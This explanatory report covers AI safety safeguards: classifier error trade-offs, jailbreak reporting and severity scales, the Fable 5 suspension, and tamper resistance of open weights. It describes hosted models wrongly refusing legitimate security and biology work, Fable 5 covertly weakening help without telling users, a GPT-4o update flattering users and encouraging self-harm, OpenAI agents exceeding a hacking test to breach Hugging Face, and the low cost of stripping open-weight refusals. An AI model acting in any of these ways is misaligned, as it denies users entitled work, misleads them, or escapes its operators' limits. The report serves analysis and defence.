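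OpenAI's answer, announced in August, leaves the host with more power to act. Under *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), software also compares a customer's requests over time without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. But OpenAI learns the type and severity of any suspected misuse, and can use this to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks the software is wrong can share the relevant text, so a business may have to give up some privacy to prove its innocence.

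Both systems were still new in the autumn. Until Anthropic's was ready, the company let eligible businesses use Fable 5 with no data retention. The real-time classifiers still applied to them, but Anthropic had introduced the 30-day rule because checking each request separately was not enough. The company evidently decided that keeping these customers was worth a temporary gap in its safeguards.

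When a review finds abuse, the host can close the account and use the case to improve its classifiers. Closing the account stops an abuser who has spent months building a trusted account, but does much less to stop one who has a supply of new accounts. It can also seriously harm an innocent user who depends on the service, and more innocent users come under suspicion than most people would guess.

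### A hundred million requests

Suppose a host receives 100 million requests and one in 100,000 is harmful, so 1,000 are harmful and 99,999,000 are harmless. The numbers are invented, but harmful requests are likely to be rare on any popular service. The host can set its classifier in two ways.

| Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
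| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 1% | 990 | 10 | About 1 million |
| Catches 99.9%, wrongly blocks 5% | 999 | 1 | About 5 million |

At the first setting, only about one blocked request in 1,000 is harmful, even though the classifier correctly identifies 99% of both harmful and harmless requests. This is because harmless requests are far more common. A host that closed accounts after a single block would mostly punish honest customers.

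Moving to the second setting stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about 4 million more harmless ones, or roughly 444,000 for each extra harmful request stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the nine requests would have led to. Almost any amount of inconvenience would be justified if one of them would have helped someone start an epidemic, but the host should choose the first setting if they would have produced nine clumsy phishing programs.

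The second setting is better than it looks in the table if attackers keep trying. Someone who makes 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, they have about a 10% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from each failure, but the calculation shows why logs matter. The host has much more reason to suspect an account with dozens of blocked requests than an account with one.

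A second check can clear many of the harmless requests blocked by mistake. According to NeuralTrust, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about hacking or biology, then a slower reasoning model to decide whether an answer breaks the rules. Suppose the host sends the million or so requests blocked at the first setting to a second check, which confirms 99% of the harmful ones and clears 95% of the harmless ones. The system then stops 980 harmful requests, ten fewer than before, and blocks 50,000 harmless ones instead of a million. The slower model reads only 1% of the traffic, which makes it affordable.

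### Why dual-use work suffers most

Wrong blocks affect some users more than others. If 2 million of the 100 million requests concern security, and 90% of the million wrong blocks fall on them, then 45% of security requests would be wrongly blocked, compared with about one in 1,000 other requests. The host could accurately report a 1% error rate even though a security engineer found the product useless.

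At the second setting, there are 5 million wrong blocks and 2 million security requests, so at least 3 million of the blocks fall on requests that aren't about security. Fable 5's first users described this kind of overreach. SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, a head of security research at IBM, found that Fable rejected harmless tasks such as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for secure code set off the safeguards, although Anthropic lists secure coding as benign. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* illustrated how strict the filters were in biology with the question "What is protein?"

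Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how the company then narrowed the classifier. Staff rewrote the rules that define harmful and harmless requests, asked experts to comment on them, generated new training examples from them and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but it gave no figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change reduced protection.

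The improvement mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Requests about virology, toxicology and designing molecules still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. A better classifier alone seems unlikely to fix this. Making a vaccine can require growing the pathogen it protects against, so an honest researcher and a dangerous one may need the same instructions.

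Anthropic also changed what it allows in cybersecurity. Fable 5.1, which replaced Fable 5 as the newest public model at the end of August, may look for flaws in source code but may not build exploits for them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic presents this as a fall in false positives, but part of the reduction came from permitting work that the old rules had blocked on purpose. Permitting that work means accepting more risk, which may well be the right decision now that free models are good at finding flaws.

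A developer can also help defenders by giving them results instead of access to the model. In August, Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't ask the model to write an exploit. This would suit the owner of the online shop but wouldn't help someone whose work doesn't fit the product, such as an investigator trying to understand an attack in progress.

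### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

Safeguards on hosted models can block legitimate security work, as happened to Hugging Face in July. Over a weekend, AI agents broke into its systems and stole passwords and other credentials. The agents turned out to be OpenAI models that had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test. Hugging Face's security team wanted a model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, which contained real attack commands. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the first hosted models it tried blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

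The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The stolen credentials listed in the log also never left the company. Hugging Face did not name the models that failed, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. Anthropic lists log analysis and responding to attacks as benign, so Fable should have helped under Anthropic's rules. Falling back to an Opus model did not solve the problem if Opus blocked the work too.

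People drew different lessons from this. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said defenders can't have their tools refusing to examine malicious files during an attack. Hugging Face's business is built on open models, but the company was more cautious in its own report. It advised defenders to prepare a model they can run themselves, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

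Sacks has a point about tasks that GLM-5.2 does equally well, because blocking them on a hosted model inconveniences defenders while an attacker with suitable hardware can use GLM-5.2. But the argument doesn't extend to everything Fable 5 can do. Anthropic blocked the model from searching for the most difficult flaws because other available models could not find them. A block makes sense only if it denies attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, which a refusal to read a victim's logs does not do.

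Vetted access could have helped only if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. Even Anthropic's two-day target, set in October for its lowest level of vetting, would be too slow for an attack that unfolds over a weekend. A host could offer emergency access to hospitals and small businesses that can't run a large model themselves, through a security firm the host has already checked, with someone available at weekends to lift mistaken blocks.

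### Fable 5's hidden limits

Hugging Face at least knew that the models had refused, but some users of Fable 5 would not have known that the model was limiting its help. Anthropic disclosed in the 319-page document that accompanied the launch that the model would deliberately give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building systems to train large models, without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 30,000 requests in the invented example above.

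The security argument for secrecy was that people who see a block know they have been detected and can try again in different words. Anthropic said the restriction would avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. But secrecy also prevents an honest user from noticing a mistake. A researcher who receives a weakened answer may abandon a good idea or publish a test that understates Fable 5's abilities. A prospective buyer who tests a model could not tell that its scores were too low.

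Critics included people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. According to Understanding AI, Nathan Lambert called any model that becomes less capable without telling its user "categorically misaligned". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and made the limits visible. Requests for this kind of help would now go openly to Opus 4.8. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

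Making the limits visible was right. A user who sees a notice can complain, rephrase an innocent question or switch to another product, and the host learns where its classifier is wrong. But visible limits did not answer the objection of Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI. Howard pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own AI research while restricting everyone else's. Outside researchers who see a notice know they have been given the weaker model, but Anthropic still decides who gets the stronger one.

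## What to do when a hosted model's safeguard fails

No developer can yet stop every jailbreak. Anthropic said so when it launched Fable 5, and it expected someone to eventually find a universal one. A host therefore needs a plan for when a safeguard fails. Anthropic had to work out much of its own plan in public, because three days after the launch the US government cut off Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak.

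### From the report to the repair

A host can fix only the failures it knows about, and outsiders often struggle to report them. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving such weapons, but researchers must first sign confidentiality agreements, which can prevent them from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

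Once a report arrives, staff try to reproduce the jailbreak on the current version of the model. They need to know how often it works, since a prompt that succeeds once in 50 attempts is a smaller problem than one that succeeds every time. They should also try it on other tasks, because a careful researcher may have demonstrated it on something harmless, and it might work equally well on something dangerous.

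Next, staff try the same tasks with other models and ordinary tools to measure the jailbreak's marginal risk. The host can then rate how serious the jailbreak is and choose a response.

| Response | When it fits | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the safeguard | The jailbreak is narrow and staff can train a classifier to recognise it | More harmless requests blocked |
| Restrict some uses or users | The danger lies in one field and a patch will take time | Honest work in that field |
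| Roll back to an earlier version | The fault arrived with an update | The update's improvements |
| Suspend the model | Serious harm is likely and no smaller step would prevent it | The whole service |

A host can combine these measures. For example, it could send every security question to a weaker model for a few days while it trains a better classifier.

The host also has to tell people about the failure, and different groups need different information. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, treats information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as separate tools, because a mechanism that combines them may be too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight. Other developers need enough technical detail to test their own models. A regulator needs to know how serious the failure is, and customers need to know what will stop working, for how long, and what they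 can use instead.

Before restoring full service, staff should confirm that the original jailbreak and its variants now fail, and count how many harmless requests the repair blocks.

### Anthropic's five-level scale

Developers had no common way to rate jailbreaks when the government acted against Fable 5. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its five levels are informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Evaluators score a jailbreak on four axes.

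| Axis | What evaluators ask | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | One specific flaw | Many targets and techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, first or second try |
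| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak might greatly help an expert hacker but take weeks of clever prompting to work. Capability gain is lower if many of the model's answers are wrong, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out the correct ones.

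The four scores add up to a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, evaluators stop there and assign CJS-0. They can raise the final level, for example when nobody can fix the weakness soon or when it gets worse combined with another jailbreak, but they can't lower it. A company therefore can't argue a bad result down afterwards, though it can still give low scores in the first place.

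Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high because the attacker would have learned a way into a huge number of systems. If someone used a jailbreak to get the same finding from a model today, the capability gain would be zero and the rating CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

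The host should date each rating and repeat it when circumstances change. Discoverability can rise suddenly if someone posts a previously secret jailbreak on a forum. Capability gain usually falls as other models improve. As with marginal risk, a rating that falls for this reason doesn't mean the total danger has fallen.

Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, many of which sell AI models or access to them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the project, but they object to developers grading their own failures, since a company that advertises its safeguards has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. They want published scoring rules and appeals to an independent expert. Eventually they would like an outside clearinghouse to collect reports, grade them, warn every affected company and publish the results after a fix. The CERT Coordination Center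 has handled reports of ordinary software flaws in much the same way since 1988.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, had proposed a different set of axes in June. Three of them resemble Anthropic's, but the fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a long conversation or an extended task that the model carries out alone. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for depth, and it probably should. Before Fable 5's launch, AISI needed only hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer automated work, which could do far more damage.

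The industry has since moved towards a common standard. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks in November, based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A shared scale would at least let a company and a government argue about the same scores, which they could not do in June.

### Eighteen days in June

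Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and hosts its models, so it had a lot to lose from a shutdown.

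At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. The order barred foreign nationals from both models wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models worldwide that night. Its older models stayed available.

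Business customers had to act quickly too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised them to find every internal tool that might call the models, including tools that automatically switched to the newest version. It also warned them to check their promises to their own customers before moving the work to a different model. A company with good records could do this in an afternoon, but many companies don't know which models their suppliers' products use.

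Anthropic said on the first evening that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government over the next two weeks, and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight other models it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. The episode would probably rate CJS-0 on the scale Anthropic published afterwards.

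This is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained were not dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have worked on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to its most capable models, but the comparison it published covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic also says CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the repair and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so its finding carries some weight even though Anthropic reported it.

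The new classifier that fixed the safeguard blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also made Fable 5 flag harmless coding requests more often after its return. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the security benefit didn't justify the help programmers lost, because attackers could still get almost everything the classifier blocked by using Haiku. Adding the classifier may still have been sensible as a way to get the model back.

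The return began on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group. The group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The jailbreak concerned Fable 5, but Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. The controls ended on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

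### Safety, punishment or both

The government said it feared hostile actors could get past Fable 5's safeguards. According to CNAS, officials said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak, and they issued the order after Anthropic neither fixed it immediately nor disabled access. CNAS also mentions jailbreaks by several companies besides Amazon, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had seen only one. Politico reported that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

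Officials had some reason to be alarmed. Anthropic had said publicly for two months that Mythos-level hacking skills were too dangerous for general release, and nobody outside the company could know within three days how far a jailbreak reached. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher who thought the company had only itself to blame because it had presented its product as a kind of weapon.

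But the order was badly matched to that fear, because it sorted users by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone is a criminal. If Anthropic had been able to apply it exactly as written, an American thief could have kept using the jailbreak while a British hospital lost its defensive tools. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from the model the company needed to repair.

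Some observers suspected that the June order came from a grudge against Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Dean Ball called the June order "simply cartoonish", whether it was legal warfare against one company or extreme hawkishness about national security, and said he couldn't tell which it was.

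The evidence for a grudge is circumstantial. An investor in Anthropic raised the alarm, and the government ended the controls within three weeks. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The administration already distrusted Anthropic, and may simply have been more willing to believe the worst about its model.

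The legality of the June order is as unclear as its motive. Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, and takes no position on whether it was lawful. Letting a foreigner use a hosted model may not count as exporting it, since the weights never leave the host's computers. Anthropic did not press such arguments in its statement. It complied with what it called a legal directive but objected to the procedure, saying that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Its court case concerned the Pentagon's decision, not the June order.

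Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order also damaged foreign users' trust in American AI. They point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model without borders, and they describe this and two other launches as responses to the shutdown. Z.ai can't have built a model overnight, so only the timing and advertising could have been a response. Still, their main point is convincing, because the shutdown gave foreign companies a new reason to keep a copy of another model.

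### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI faced a very different failure when a GPT-4o update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI says it finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The restoration took about a day, and users had a working chatbot throughout.

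This was easier than the Fable 5 case for several reasons. The update had introduced the fault, so rolling it back fixed the problem. Jailbreaks often exploit weaknesses that older versions share, and a rollback doesn't fix those. Users were also posting the model's absurd praise online, so OpenAI didn't need a secret report to learn of the problem. And it could act without the agreement of a government or another company.

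OpenAI responded quickly once it recognised the problem, though even three days was a long time for someone already thinking about self-harm. The company had also missed an earlier chance to catch it. Before the release, some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version, but a model that flatters people will do well in a trial that measures whether they like it.

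### Too slow, or too drastic

When a host reacts too slowly, reports go unanswered, a published jailbreak still works weeks later, and the company learns of the harm from victims or journalists instead of its own logs. The automated reply Barton-Cooper received from xAI is a clear example. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may make this worse, because a written record of a danger could later help prove that the company was negligent.

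Anthropic's plan for future jailbreaks addresses only part of this. The company promised that a team would watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and it now accepts reports about cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 from anyone, without requiring a confidentiality agreement or offering payment. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to start working on temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, which is very late to start urgent work. Anthropic gave no deadlines for less severe cases, and it could easily improve the plan by setting one for each severity level.

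When a service is withdrawn on thin evidence, the people who order the withdrawal can't put their reasons in writing, nobody has checked whether other models do the same thing, and the withdrawal affects a huge number of users who have nothing to do with the danger. The service then returns with little changed. The Fable 5 suspension closely fits this description. Anthropic says the model was available to hundreds of millions of people, and after 18 days the main visible change to its safeguards was one more classifier.

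Officials sometimes have to suspend a model before they know whether they need to, so it is fairer to judge them on whether they checked what they could in the time they had. Anthropic had a rough comparison with other models on the day of the order. CAISI's staff could have repeated it over the weekend while Fable 5 sent all security questions to Opus 4.8. Rerouting those questions would have contained the reported danger without taking the model away from everyone else. If the comparison had shown that the jailbreak gave attackers something new, a full suspension on Monday would have been much easier to defend.

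Officials who act on thin evidence can also focus on the wrong product. In July the research group FAR.AI measured how much it would cost to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. The government had restricted the two that withstood them. This suggests that officials should test rival models before acting on a report about one. It doesn't prove that they chose wrongly, because Fable 5 had its new classifier by the time of the test, and a weak safeguard matters less on a model with less dangerous abilities.

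Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Earlier testing is useful, but Fable 5 had already undergone thousands of hours of it, some with the government's help, before Amazon found a way past the safeguards. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency also run a permanent process for handling jailbreaks found after release, which would include reproducing the attack and matching the response to its severity. Any dispute between officials and a company could then be about the result of a test rather than whether one had been done.

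## Safeguards that stay with downloadable weights

Anthropic could repair Fable 5 for every user at once, but a downloadable model keeps only the protection its developer built into the weights before release. That protection also has to withstand further training by people who want to remove it, an ability researchers call tamper resistance. Researchers have made this protection much stronger since 2025, but not yet expensive to remove.

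### What refusal training leaves behind

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Refusal training uses far less data and leaves most of that knowledge in place. Undoing refusal training also takes little data, because the model already has knowledge of subjects such as chemistry and only has to be trained to stop refusing.

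Refusals still help, because most people never alter a model's weights. A shop's chatbot should decline to explain how to make a bomb even if the owner never thought about the question. But a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to assume that people will alter some copies so that they refuse nothing. A model that had never learned the dangerous material would be safer.

### Filtering the training data

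Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data before pretraining begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford tested this method by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They filtered out text about biology that could be relevant to weapons.

The researchers first drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then used software to search the training data for those terms. In the main stage of training, about 92% of the documents contained too few of the terms to raise concern and were kept. The filter discarded the other 8%. In a shorter final stage, a strict version of the filter again discarded every document the search had flagged, while a milder version used a classifier to keep the harmless ones. Running the classifier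 took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

The researchers tested what the filtered models hadn't learned with a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They had to clean up the set first, because a model could get 46% of the four-option questions right by always picking the longest answer. On a harder version, in which the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

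Researchers measure tamper resistance by training the protected model on the kind of material the developer removed and recording how much training it takes to restore the ability. This can only overestimate the protection, since a better attacker might need less training. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of text. That is more than ten times as long as the best defences that developers add after pretraining, which often fail within a few dozen steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid the defences added after pretraining.

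The tenfold advantage is real, but the baseline is very weak. The models had learned from 550 billion tokens, and the longest attack used only about 0.06% as much text. A year later, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack would cost less than $100 for someone who already had the right data.

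Getting the data may be the harder part. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues point out that the public question set and its accompanying documents belong to a collection that cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. This is a good reason to expect filtering to stop a lone amateur, but less reason to expect it to stop everyone, because a single capable group could assemble the data and share the retrained model.

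Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a relevant passage with each question, the filtered models answered well. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself, but a person could then find them too, so the model may add little. Filtering doesn't reliably prevent behaviour that needs no rare facts either, such as being abusive or trying to help with a crime.

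The team also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them, perhaps because even false documents made the models more familiar with the subject.

### Does filtering work on large models?

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, published the newest test of filtering alone. They used protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

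Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The largest unfiltered model was much better than the smallest at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Filtered models improved only 36% as much with size on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Among viral families, only retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, showed a clear loss on this test.

Training on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. Restoring the largest model took the most computing and cost only about $80. Viral protein sequences are in public databases, so an attacker wouldn't face the shortage of data that might protect a language model.

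If the cost kept growing in proportion to size, restoring a model as big as GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion weights, would cost around $20,000. That would deter a hobbyist but not a serious criminal group. The estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from protein models to a different kind of model that is 250 times as large.

There is little direct evidence on how well filtering works in large language models. GLM-5.3 has 109 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found a version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, which is also larger than those models. It is hard to tell whether the model's size or a poor filter caused this, because developers rarely say how much data they removed or how they chose it. Filtering probably reduces a large model's knowledge, but the protection measured at 6.9 billion weights may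 not carry over to much larger models.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. One common method, RMU, trains the model so that its internal activity on a dangerous topic resembles noise, while its activity on other topics stays the same. Circuit breaking similarly shifts the model's activity on dangerous material away from its original pattern. A developer can apply either method to a finished model, which takes much less compute than training a new one on filtered data.

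Unlearning often hides knowledge rather than removing it, so it can look as good as filtering until someone attacks the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, an unlearning method called circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions. But Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) compared several defences on language models of up to about 1 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. On the largest model, adding RMU to filtering multiplied the amount of text an attacker needed by only about 1.5. It also did the most damage to the model's answers on biology, the neighbouring subject the researchers wanted to preserve.

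Unlearning is still worth combining with filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking made it harder for models to use dangerous passages supplied with a question, which filtering couldn't do. But neither method, alone or combined with the other, withstood an attack that both trained the models further and supplied such passages.

### Training weights to resist change

Developers can try to make the weights themselves resistant to later training by simulating attacks while training the model and adjusting the weights until the attacks work less well. This takes a lot of computing power and can damage the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues left TAR, a well-known method of this kind, out of their study, partly because earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and gave only limited resistance to fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly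 capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) concluded that people needed only minutes and dozens of training examples to undo the methods then available.

Glarou and Jaggi got a much better result by suppressing the unwanted knowledge throughout pretraining. They filtered out medical documents as usual but set some aside, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting those documents. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model match an unfiltered one.

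| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering and RMU | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million weights | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million weights | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion weights | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest model size, the attacker needed about 20 times as much text against suppression as against filtering alone. Suppression's advantage grew with each step up in size, which is encouraging for large models. General ability fell only slightly, but answers on biology got somewhat worse.

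These are still small amounts of text, though. Two million tokens is roughly 20 books, and filtering alone lasted for about one book. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the tests measure different things. A model can learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which makes them easier to predict, long before it can answer an expert's questions. The suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than the filtered ones at the end of the longest attack.

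The table also shows that when filtering was the only safeguard, undoing it did not take more text in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models. So there isn't yet a reliable way to predict how well filtering will hold up in a model a hundred times larger.

Developers could also confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the model during pretraining, then delete that part before publishing the weights. They would have a full version for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else. This resembles Anthropic's split between Mythos 5 and Fable 5, except that the public version would lack the dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown this only at small scale.

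### How GLM-5.3's safeguards held up

Z.ai's announced protections for GLM-5.3 relied more on controlling access than on removing knowledge. KrASIA reports that the company's "trusted access" programme at first limited the most sensitive security functions to selected partners and verified users. It could restrict Z.ai's own service but not a downloaded copy. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* accurately describes the guardrails as temporary. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and alter the model for almost any purpose.

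Downloaded copies of GLM-5.3 still had its trained refusals, but these were weak. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that attackers using simple techniques could get past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Even at 64%, an attacker who makes three independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. The comparison fairly reflects what an attacker faces in practice, but it doesn't show that Claude's weights are much more resistant, because Claude's protections include classifiers outside the weights.

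Other testers found similar weaknesses in other open-weight models. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. Open-weight developers could therefore probably make their models refuse much more often. This would hinder casual misuse, though a determined user could still remove the refusals.

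Removing safeguards from downloadable weights is inexpensive. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that altered image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

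There is less evidence about altered copies of GLM-5.3 itself. Its page listed three fine-tuned versions after nine days, but these may still refuse harmful requests, and the count excludes copies that people keep private or upload without naming the original. The number of copies matters less than whether a working one is easy to find, since anyone with the hardware can run the same copy.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out

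Z.ai could not easily have kept hacking skill out of GLM-5.3 by filtering its training data. Blanco gives the title of the company's announcement as "GLM-5.3: Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", which links the hacking skill to ordinary programming. A programmer must understand how a program can go wrong to repair a flaw, and an attacker needs much of the same understanding to exploit it. Removing everything that teaches this would make the model a poor programmer and of little use to defenders.

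Dangerous biology is easier to separate because much of it consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents. A model can't easily work out the result of a laboratory experiment it has never read about. A filter can remove those documents from the training data and leave the model able to write letters, translate and program.

Filtering pretraining data would also not have prevented GLM-5.3's biggest improvement in hacking, which came from later training. Z.ai could have left practice at finding software flaws out of that training. The published model would then have been less dangerous at release, but a skilled team could have added the practice later, since a computer can check whether an exploit works.

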